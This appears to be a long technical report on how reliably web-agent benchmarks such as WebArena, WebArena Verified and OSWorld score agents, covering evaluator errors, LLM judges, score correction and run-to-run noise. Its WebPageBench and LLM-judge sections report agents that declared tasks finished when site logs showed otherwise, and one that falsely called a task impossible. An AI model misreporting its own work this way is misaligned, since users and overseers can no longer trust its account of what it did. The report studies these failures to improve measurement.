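WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts for different reasons. On WebArena, the evaluator rejected acceptable answers. It failed one agent that had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. On AssistantBench, agents had trouble using the live web. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error on DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA on Google. OSWorld's broken tasks include one in which the agent must report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

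WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24, which fits its use of database checks, but the samples are very small. WebArena had 5 wrong verdicts in 23, so its true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's could still be above 10%. Excluding OSWorld, the four web benchmarks had 13 wrong verdicts in 93, or 14%.

The estimate also depends on the reviewer. On the 104 cases that everyone reviewed, the two models' and two human groups' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Some disagreement is expected because Dong and colleagues included every case that had divided the models.

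*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The model ran in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written hints about procedure, and always with a memory aid. Reviewers then checked every recorded failure and changed a verdict only if the site's state, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had completed the task. The agent's own notes were not enough. In one episode, the agent noted substantial progress on a sales report, but it had only entered the dates and never run the report, so the failure stood.

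| Setting | Passes by the evaluator | Passes after review | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 5.45 |
| 15 steps with hints | 49 | 61 | 7.27 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 8.49 |
| 25 steps with hints | 51 | 63 | 7.27 |

In each setting, 8% to 11% of the recorded failures were wrong verdicts, about half the share that Dong and colleagues found on WebArena. The difference may come from the tasks, the agents, the reviewers' standards or the small samples. At 15 steps, the evaluator passed 49 tasks in each setting, while reviewers passed 58 in one and 61 in the other. That three-task gap could easily be chance.

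Both audits reviewed only recorded failures, so they could find false negatives but not false positives, and their corrections could only raise scores. In the AgentRewardBench data, 17 of the 81 WebArena passes were wrong. If the same share applied to Gan and colleagues' best setting, about 11 of its 51 original passes would be wrong, almost cancelling the 12 successes that the reviewers recovered. There is no evidence that the share applies to GPT-5.5, but an audit that also reviewed passes could have shown whether it does.

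### How WebArena Verified repairs the scoring

WebArena Verified, ServiceNow's corrected edition of WebArena, keeps the original sites but scores the tasks differently. ServiceNow reviewed all 812 instructions, stored answers and evaluators, and removed the LLM judge and partial text matching. Its *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* demonstrates the new method with a task in which the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023.

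1. The agent returns its answer in JSON, a structured text format, with separate fields for the type of task, the outcome and the data. The type is retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page.
2. The evaluator converts the data to a standard form according to its type. "Jan" and "January" both become "january", and 12 becomes 12.0. Similar rules cover dates, prices, URLs and coordinates.
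3. It compares the converted answer with the stored one, field by field.
4. Where a task depends on the agent's actions, the evaluator also reads the recorded network traffic and checks the address, the type of request and the site's response.
5. The episode passes only if every check succeeds.

The type field removes one source of false positives. The original WebArena could pass an agent that opened the correct page without retrieving the data. In the new edition, such an agent fails the retrieval task if it labels the episode as navigation. The outcome field replaces the catch-all answer "N/A" with specific codes, such as "not found" or "permission denied".

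The evaluator needs only the answer and the traffic log, so testers can re-score old episodes when someone finds a faulty rule. It records its version and a checksum (a short fingerprint of its code and the task data) so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same rules.

With the stricter format, a good agent can now fail by putting the right answer in the wrong form. ServiceNow says modern models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, which is plausible, but formatting mistakes still happen. Gan and colleagues traced 9 of 102 failures by GPT-5.5 to browser commands in an invalid format.

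The only published figure for how much the repairs helped is ambiguous. The abstract of the 2025 workshop paper from ServiceNow reports that the repairs reduced false negatives "by approximately 11%" for one baseline agent, but it does not specify whether this means percent or percentage points. If an agent completes 400 of the 812 tasks and the old evaluator rejects 100 of those successes, the false negative rate is 25%. A reduction of 11 percent, which is closer to the wording, would leave 89 wrong rejections and raise the agent's score by 1.4 points. A reduction of 11 percentage points would lower the rate to 14%, leave 56 wrong rejections and raise the score by 5.4 points.

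Sources also disagree about the size of WebArena Verified Hard, a subset meant to make testing cheaper. The workshop abstract gives 137 tasks and a cost saving of 83%, while ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* documentation gives 258 tasks, probably because the subset was later revised. According to the documentation, the larger set came from a statistical model of difficulty fitted to trajectories from eight agents. It excludes tasks that use only the map site and includes all 48 tasks that span several sites. It would save about 68% if every task cost the same. Anyone reporting a "Hard" score should say which set they used.

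### When agents declare success

In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said they had done with what the websites recorded. They built six Russian-language mock sites, including a marketplace, a hotel search and a railway ticket office. Each time an agent does something meaningful, the page logs an event with details such as the item and quantity added to a cart. A task passes if the log contains every event it requires, and no model takes part in the decision.

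In one task, the agent has to buy an economy-tariff ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg. The log must show the right departure city, destination, date, train and tariff, an item added to the cart and a successful payment. An agent that gets only the tariff wrong meets six of the seven conditions and fails. For quantities, only the final value counts, so an agent that should add two items fails if it adds a third.

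This method doesn't depend on how an answer is worded, or on whether the agent picks a date from a pop-up calendar or types it in. But it can still produce false positives because, except for quantities, a condition generally holds if a matching event occurred at any time, in any order. An agent that first chose the economy tariff and then switched to a more expensive one might pass, unless a later event also recorded the tariff. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether agents can exploit the rules.

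Twenty-four combinations of model and scaffold each attempted 152 tasks once. In 18 of the 24, the agent declared more tasks finished than the log showed. GPT-5.6-luna in the OpenManus scaffold had the widest gap, at 41 percentage points. It declared every task finished but met the conditions on only 59%.

The scaffold strongly influenced these declarations. In OpenHands, the same GPT model declared 63.8% of the tasks finished, and the log showed that 62.5% were. Gemini-3.8-flash in OpenHands declared only 46.1% finished, while the log showed 57.2%. Most of the other model-scaffold pairs that declared too few successes also used OpenHands. The difference between declared and logged success is therefore a poor measure of a model's honesty, since much of it comes from how the scaffold ends an episode.

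The gap matters for any evaluator that relies on the agent's own account. An LLM judge that accepted GPT-5.6-luna's own account in OpenManus would have given it a score of 100%.

### Are newer LLM judges better?

In 2025, Lù and colleagues found several reasons why judges wrongly passed agents. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column but chose the second item in the first row. The agent stated in its reasoning that this was the correct position, and the judge accepted the claim. Another agent reported its task as impossible even though the travel time it needed was on the screen. The judge noticed the travel time but overlooked the false report. Judges were even worse at detecting unwanted side effects. When a judge using GPT-4o mini flagged a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

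In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), two agents attempt the same task and the user votes for one of them or declares a tie. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and o4-mini, then voted on 25 of these comparisons. GPT-4o matched the user's vote 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. The 68% figure is often quoted, and Yuan and colleagues cite it as evidence that automatic evaluation is unreliable, but it measures agreement on which agent the user preferred, not on whether an agent succeeded.

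When Anupam and colleagues asked new people to vote on the same comparisons, the new majority matched the original votes only 63.2% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did. Most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. Without ties, the new majority agreed with every original vote. Anupam and colleagues conclude that a sizable gap exists between models and people, but give no figure for the models without ties. The 68% is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4o was a worse judge than another person would have been.

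Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, ran the most detailed test of judges from 2026. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, first writes a checklist from the instruction alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each item and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. A separate step looks for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty along with a product. The final verdict depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

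Rosset and colleagues compared this judge with two older ones. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge, which comes with Online-Mind2Web, reads selected screenshots and the list of actions. They tested the judges on two sets of episodes from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled one set of 140 episodes, and outside annotators labelled the other set of 106 Online-Mind2Web episodes.

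| Judge and model | FNR, 140 episodes | FPR, 140 episodes | FNR, 106 episodes | FPR, 106 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 12% | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 44% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 33% | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 57% | 7% | 29% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 32% | 1% | 31% | 8% |

Switching both older judges to a newer model, GPT-5.2, made them wrongly pass fewer episodes but wrongly fail more. The Universal Verifier wrongly passed by far the fewest episodes, but it still wrongly failed about a third of the successful ones.

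The second test is fairer, because Rosset and colleagues had used the 140 in-house episodes while developing their judge. However, the accuracy figures imply that only about 17 of the second test's 106 episodes were successes, so the 31% FNR comes from about five misjudged episodes.

People disagreed on many of these cases too. Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The outside annotators' kappa with one another was 0.53 to 0.57, and the Universal Verifier's kappa with their combined labels was 0.58. After reading the judge's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed mistakes they had missed, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation.

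*PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, reports higher agreement. On each of three measures, its LLM judge matched human labels in 88% to 97% of 100 cases. But raw agreement can be misleading when most episodes are failures. If only 10% of episodes succeed, a judge that marks every episode as a failure agrees with people 90% of the time.

In Dong and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet acted as judges alongside two groups of humans. On the 104 cases that everyone reviewed, the models agreed with the human groups on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the two human groups agreed with each other on 86%. These cases were unusually difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

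Screenshots clearly helped these newer judges. Without them, GPT-5.5 detected 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude detected 6 instead of 10. In BrowserArena, by contrast, GPT-4o agreed with people more often when it read only the text record (79%) than when it also saw animations of the episode (68%). Perhaps newer models make better use of images. How a judge receives them may also matter, which is why the Universal Verifier selects screenshots for each question instead of supplying them all at once.

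### Correcting a success rate

If an evaluator's error rates are known, they can be used to estimate the true success rate. Let *p* be the true rate and *s* the measured one. The evaluator passes a share 1 − FNR of the real successes and a share FPR of the real failures, so

*s* = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

For the four agents together on WebArena, the official rules gave *s* = 26.1%, with FNR = 46.2% and FPR = 8.9%. The formula gives (0.261 − 0.089) / (1 − 0.462 − 0.089), or 38.4%, which matches the experts' figure. This match is expected because the error rates come from the same episodes.

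The formula also implies that if an evaluator has the same error rates for two agents, it multiplies the true gap between their success rates by 1 − FNR − FPR. For the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, on the 140 in-house episodes, this factor is 1 − 0.24 − 0.45 = 0.31, so a true lead of ten points would look like a lead of about three. Apart from chance, the better agent still comes out ahead as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

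An evaluator that treats two agents differently can reverse their ranking. This happened with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL in AgentRewardBench's WebArena episodes (78 per agent).

| How success was decided | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| Official rules | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o judge | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| Official rules, corrected with shared error rates | 37.3% | 45.9% |

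Experts put GPT-4o ahead by nine percentage points, but both automatic evaluators put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The counts show why the rules did so. GPT-4o had 33 real successes but only 20 passes, so the rules must have rejected at least 13 of its successes (39%). Qwen2.5-VL had 26 real successes and 23 passes, so the rules must have rejected at least 3 (12%). Some of the gaps between the two agents may be due to chance, but the difference in how the rules treated them is large.

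The last row shows both scores corrected with error rates averaged across all four agents. This correction widens Qwen2.5-VL's false lead from about four points to almost nine. Restoring the right order would require separate error rates for each agent.

Error rates from one set of episodes may not apply to another, either. WebJudge passed 32.2% of Fara-7B's episodes on the whole of Online-Mind2Web. With the error rates from the 106 labelled episodes (an FNR of 12% and an FPR of 40%), the formula gives an impossible true success rate of −16%. The labelled episodes evidently weren't representative of the full run, even though the agent and the benchmark were the same. It is safer for people to check a random sample of both passes and failures from every agent in the comparison, and to calculate the judge's error rates separately for each agent.

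## How many runs does it take to show that one agent is better?

Even with a perfect evaluator, the weaker of two agents can score higher by luck. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran several agents three times each on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. With Qwen 3.6-27B as the model for both, a plain agent scored 47.1%, 44.4% and 46.5%, and ASI, an agent that writes reusable functions as it works, scored 47.1%, 43.9% and 40.1%. A team running each agent once could have found ASI 2.7 points ahead or 7.0 points behind.

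### Where the variation comes from

A score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's creators happened to write. WebArena's 812 tasks are a small selection of what people do on the kinds of sites it covers, and another 812 would have given a somewhat different result. If a benchmark uses seeds, the score also depends on which variants the tester runs, since one product may be harder to find than another. The model adds randomness because it usually samples each token according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The environment can also change between runs, as when a page loads slowly or a live site shows a pop-up.

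Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this into a simple model. The score on task *i* is *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the average the agent would get over endless attempts at that task and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of one attempt. If a tester runs *n* independent tasks once each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]) / *n*

Var(*x*) is the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder for the agent than others. E[*σ*²] is the average variance between attempts at the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two parts data noise and prediction noise. Running the same tasks again averages out prediction noise, but only adding more tasks reduces the effect of data noise.

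The environment doesn't fit neatly into either part, because random delays act like prediction noise but lasting conditions can favour one agent. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, compared two control programs on WebArena Verified. In all 12 comparable settings, one program did better in a clean environment and the other did better in a moderately stressed one. More runs in the clean environment would have made the testers more confident in that ranking without showing them that it reversed under stress.

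### The standard error of a success rate

The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the one a tester would get with unlimited tasks of the same kind. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of a success rate is largest at 50%, where it is 3.9 percentage points for the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite and 1.75 points for the 812 tasks of the full WebArena. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so for a score of 50% it runs from roughly 42% to 58% on WebArena-Lite and from 47% to 53% on the full benchmark.

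In 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues reported WebArena scores of 36.2% ± 1.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 31.4% ± 1.6 for GPT-4o, where the ± values are standard errors. The standard error of the 4.8-point difference is √(1.7² + 1.6²) = 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 9.4 points. Claude was probably better, but its true lead could have been tiny. The evidence is a little weaker than the interval suggests, because the study compared six models, which make 15 pairs, and with that many comparisons chance alone will sometimes produce a lead this large.

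On AssistantBench, o1 Mini had the top score of 6.9% ± 2.2 and Claude had 5.2% ± 1.5. The difference is 1.7 points with a standard error of 2.7. The 95% interval runs from −3.5 to 6.9 points, so these results provide almost no evidence about which model was better.

Testers can work out in advance how many tasks they need. A common target is a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For two agents tested on separate tasks, the number per agent is about

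*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference. For a three-point difference around a success rate of 50%, this gives about 4,400 tasks, more than five times as many as WebArena has. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

An unreliable evaluator makes a real lead harder to detect. With the error rates that experts found for WebArena's official rules, a true lead of three points would look like less than one and a half, and testers would need about five times as many tasks to show it.

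### Thirty-three templates are not 330 tasks

WorkArena L1 has 33 templates, and Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran each with ten seeds. They calculated the standard error of 2.7 points for Claude's 56.4% as if the 330 results were independent. But an agent that can't operate a certain type of form will probably fail on it with all ten seeds, so the tenth result adds little information to the first nine.

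Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different ones, and 1 if every seed of a template gives the same result. For equal groups of *m* results, Miller's formula for clustered errors simplifies to a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The effective number of independent tasks is the number of episodes divided by the design effect. The standard error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

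Suppose *ρ* is 0.5 on WorkArena L1, which is an assumed value, not a measured one. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 330 episodes carry about as much information as 60 independent tasks, and the standard error rises from 2.7 points to more than 6. Claude's 11-point lead over GPT-4o on this benchmark looks secure with the smaller standard error but would not be with the larger one. Comparing the two models template by template could recover some of the lost precision.

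The correction matters much more on some benchmarks than on others. Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as the simple ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. WebArena has the same problem in a milder form, since each of its templates yields 3.4 tasks on average. With the same assumed correlation, its standard error at a 50% success rate would rise from 1.75 to about 2.6 percentage points. ServiceNow reports WebArena Verified results as averages over templates, with 95% confidence intervals.

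Which error to report depends on whether the claim is about these tasks or about office work on ServiceNow in general. If a company wants an agent for exactly these 33 jobs, the templates are not a sample of anything larger, and the only uncertainty comes from the seeds, the model and the environment. The simple error then needs no correction for clustering. If anything it is too large, because it includes differences in difficulty between templates, which are fixed in this case and not random. With *ρ* at 0.5, the error for the fixed set would be about 1.9 points.

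### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents usually attempt the same tasks, so testers can compare them more precisely by subtracting their scores task by task. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, this removes much of the variation in difficulty. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 2Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B) / *n*, where the covariance measures how far the agents tend to do well or badly on the same tasks.

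With pass-or-fail scoring, only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help show which agent is better. Gan and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with and without written hints on WebArena-Lite, using verdicts that reviewers had corrected. The agent passed 63 of the 165 tasks with hints and 57 without. The result was the same either way on 131 tasks. Of the other 34, the agent passed 20 only with hints and 14 only without them.

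If the hints made no difference, each of those 34 tasks would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would then occur in 39.2% of experiments (*p* = .392). The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a useful one. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the split would have had to be at least 24 to 10, a lead of 8.5 points.

Pairing still reduced the standard error of the difference from 5.3 points, calculated as if the two scores were independent, to 3.5. Without pairing, the testers would have needed more than twice as many tasks to match that precision. To detect a three-point lead between agents that disagree on 20% of tasks, a paired test needs about 1,700 tasks, still twice as many as WebArena has, while an unpaired test needs about 4,400.

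### How much does the same agent vary?

Most teams run a web agent once and report the score, but several have recently repeated their runs. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of a GPT-5-mini agent on WebArena, VisualWebArena and SCUBA, a benchmark on customer-management software. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart. Hajimiri and colleagues saw a wider spread with GPT-5.4-mini on 106 forum tasks, where their plain agent scored 38.7%, 35.9% and 29.3%. On the same tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 47.2% and 48.1%.

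On live sites, *PersonaTrail* repeated its evaluation three times for two of its six models, because repeating everything would have taken millions of browser steps. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. In the largest experiment, which is on programming, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 trajectories. It ran three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

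| Experiment | Tasks | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Best minus worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 180 (WebArena, GitLab) | 3 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 466 (VisualWebArena, shopping) | 3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Hajimiri and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 106 (WebArena, forum) | 3 | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| Hajimiri and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 106 (WebArena, forum) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
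| *PersonaTrail*, two models | up to 2,524 (live sites) | 3 | up to 1.4 | not given |
| *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra | 50 (OSWorld) | 5 | 1.8 | not given |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, 12 configurations | 500 (programming) | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 2.2 to 6.0 |

Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional workflows in business software, a Qwen model earned 0.80 of the available credit on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

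Three runs are too few to measure the spread well. Ye and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a method that lets an agent keep notes on what it has learned from earlier tasks. The gap between its best and worst shopping scores was 3.2 points after three runs and 8.0 after six. Its average lead over the plain agent on WebArena was 1.5 points after three runs (*p* = .23) and 1.4 after six (*p* = .07), so even six complete runs of each agent were not enough to show whether the method helped.

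### Is the model's randomness a minor problem?

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues call the randomness of language models "less concerning" than other obstacles to reproducing a result. They reason that the noise is independent, so it averages out over many tasks, and that setting the temperature to 0 removes most of it.

The argument about averaging holds up fairly well for a single score. In the three WebArena runs by Ye and colleagues, the plain agent passed 43.3% of tasks every time and 34.6% never, so only 22.1% had mixed results. From these figures, prediction noise accounts for about 30% of the variance of a one-run score, and differences between tasks account for the other 70%. In five of WebArena's six task groups, the spread between runs was no larger than it would be if the noise on each task were independent. A standard error calculated with the usual formula already includes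 this noise.

Noise affects comparisons between agents more, because both scores contain it and running the agents on the same tasks doesn't remove it. With this much noise, two runs of the same agent on 812 tasks would differ by more than 2.6 points one time in twenty. On 165 tasks, that threshold rises to almost six points. Two runs would also disagree on about 15% of tasks, or 24 out of 165. Gan and colleagues take their 34 changed results to show where hints alter the agent's behaviour. If GPT-5.5 is about as variable as GPT-5-mini, most of those changes could have happened without any hints. A second run of each version would have helped to show which changes the hints caused.

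Results still vary between runs at temperature 0. Hajimiri and colleagues ran their plain agent at temperature 0, and it produced the nine-point spread described above. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests coding agents on web development, compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0 and found different results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). Bjarnason and colleagues found at least as much variation between runs at temperature 0 as at the models' usual settings.

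One cause is that model servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group incoming requests. This occasionally changes a token, which then affects the agent's later steps. In one programming task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

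Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it changes the agent being tested. Bjarnason and colleagues saw this with DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming. In one scaffold, its average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0. Even where the average stays the same, lowering the temperature may only shift variance from repeated runs to differences between questions. Suppose an agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across yes-or-no questions. At temperature 0, the agent always succeeds on questions where its chance was above one half and always fails on the rest. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

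When agents learn during a test, the noise isn't independent across tasks either. WebArena's map sometimes failed to load, and an agent using ReasoningBank then estimated a driving time from the two places' coordinates. The evaluator accepted the answer, and the agent saved the technique as a lesson and reused it in later tasks. How often it did so depended on how early in the run the lesson appeared. With GPT-5-mini, the two memory methods that Ye and colleagues tested increased variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank did so in only 5 of 12 cases, so the effect depends on the model.

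The order of the tasks also matters for such agents. ReasoningBank averaged 56.3% on WebArena in the default order, which starts with easier tasks, but 49.8% and 50.7% in two shuffled orders. The plain agent scored 54.8%. Repeated runs in the default order would not have revealed the effect of task order.

### Success at least once, or every time

Repeated runs allow testers to report more than an average. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the estimates are

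pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs. There are ten ways to pick two of those runs. One pair contains only failures and three pairs contain only successes, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. The ordinary success rate, 60%, is pass@1.

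Pass@*k* is useful when someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the others, as a programmer can by running tests. It is a poor guide to tasks with lasting effects, such as booking a flight, because repeated attempts could leave the customer with several bookings. For those tasks, pass^*k* is closer to what a user would want to know, which is whether they can leave the agent to do the job every week.

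| Agent and benchmark | Average | At least one of 3 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, WebArena | 54.8% | 65.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 66.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, SCUBA | 29.7% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WebArena shopping | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, WebArena shopping | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% |

The first three rows come from Ye and colleagues and the last two from Hajimiri and colleagues. None of these figures can be calculated from the average alone. If GPT-5-mini had the same 54.8% chance on every WebArena task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 91% of tasks and every time on 16%. The real figures are much closer together because most tasks are either easy or nearly impossible for the agent. Comparing one agent's pass@3 with another's pass@1 would also be misleading, since the same agent scores ten points higher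 on WebArena under pass@3 than under pass@1.

GPT-6 Astra was more consistent in *cua-speedrun*. It earned full credit on 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. A tester would learn very little by running it again on those tasks. The main uncertainty is how it would do on other tasks. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of its full-credit rate is nearly five points.

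### More runs or more tasks?

For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, repeated runs quickly reduce the uncertainty. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of *s*, each agent needs about 2*s*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² runs to detect a difference of *d*. Bjarnason and colleagues apply this reasoning to their median standard deviation of 1.5 points and get 9 runs per agent for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. A three-point difference would take 4. On WebArena, the noise in the GPT-5-mini runs implies a standard deviation of about one point, so two runs of each agent should be enough to detect a three-point difference on those 812 tasks, though a noisier agent would need more.

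For a claim about web tasks in general, repeating the same tasks adds only a little precision. With the same GPT-5-mini figures, running WebArena three times instead of once would reduce the standard error from 1.75 to 1.56 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 1.46. For a fixed number of task attempts, using more tasks reduces the error more than repeating the same ones. Running 812 tasks once gives an error of 1.75 points, while running 137 tasks six times, which takes about as many attempts, gives 3.7.

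Price often determines how many runs researchers do. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for each run of WebArena with GPT-5-mini, so three runs each of two agents cost about $150. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team paid an average of over $450 for an evaluation on Online-Mind2Web, which has only 300 tasks. At that price, the same six runs would cost over $2,700.

Smaller subsets save money but raise the smallest difference a test can detect. The table assumes a success rate of 50%, one run per task, 80% power and, for the paired test, agents that disagree on 20% of tasks. It does not account for clustering, which would make every figure worse.

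| Task set | Tasks | Standard error (points) | Detectable lead, unpaired (points) | Detectable lead, paired (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena Verified Hard, as first announced | 137 | 4.3 | 17 | 11 |
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | 3.9 | 15 | 10 |
| WebArena Verified Hard, current documentation | 258 | 3.1 | 12 | 8 |
| WebArena | 812 | 1.75 | 7 | 4 |

A well-chosen subset can do better than this. Suppose two agents disagree on 160 of the 812 tasks, with one winning 92 and the other 68, a lead of three points on the full benchmark. If all 160 were among the 258 hard tasks, the subset would give the same paired result with about a third as many runs, and the lead would be nine points. But nobody knows beforehand where two new agents will disagree. ServiceNow picked the 258 tasks using earlier agents' results, so a new agent that had become worse at easy tasks could lose points on the full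 benchmark but not on the subset.

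## When can two published scores be compared?

Three recent papers report success rates of 67.9%, 69.6% and 77.8% on WebArena or its corrected edition, WebArena Verified. These figures don't form a ranking because each team ran a different test.

*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 67.9% on WebArena Verified, using the benchmark's own evaluator. Its interface lets a model search the web, read saved pages and operate live ones. The team ran only 789 of the 812 tasks because they could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require. The agent had 50 turns per task.

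The 77.8% is an average over three models. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Baya, an agent that writes a complete program for a task before it sees any content from the website, which protects it from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. They kept 581 tasks, leaving out map tasks, tasks that span several sites, and another 42 that they judged ambiguous or impossible. Baya mostly calls a site's programming interface (API) instead of clicking through its pages, so WebArena Verified's check of browser traffic can't score it. They used the original benchmark's checks of answers and site contents instead. They also changed the tasks that had asked agents to open a certain page, so that agents had to report something that appears only on that page.

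The 69.6% is the score of Surfer 2, an agent from H Company. The company tested it on all 812 tasks of the original WebArena, but wrote a separate prompt for each category of site, corrected 71 tasks and replaced text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Without the corrections, the agent scored 67.4%. Both scores use the judges, so they don't show how much changing the evaluator affected the result. *Surfer 2* also reports that minor changes in prompt wording could move accuracy by 5–10%, far more than the gap between Surfer 2 and WEB$HELL.

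Leaving out a few tasks can change a score much less than leaving out many. Surfer 2's score corresponds to 565 passes on 812 tasks. On the 789 tasks that Kim and colleagues ran, its score would be between 68.7% and 71.6%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks it had passed. On the 581 tasks that Chow and colleagues kept, its score could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

### One model, scores from 26% to 73%

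Kim et al. and Chow et al. both tested GPT-5.6 Luna, so their results show how much one model's score can vary. The table below includes two ReAct agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Their totals come from adding up their results on each site.

| Scaffold | Tasks | Budget per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch-then-Explore, built for web search | 789 | 50 turns | 26.4% |
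| CLI-Anything Browser | 789 | 50 turns | 57.5% |
| Combined search, browser and file tools | 789 | 50 turns | 57.8% |
| WEB$HELL | 789 | 50 turns | 67.9% |
| ReAct, browser only | 581 | 30 actions | 62.0% |
| ReAct, browser and API | 581 | 30 actions | 70.4% |
| Baya | 581 | up to 4 programs, 15 minutes to write each | 72.8% |

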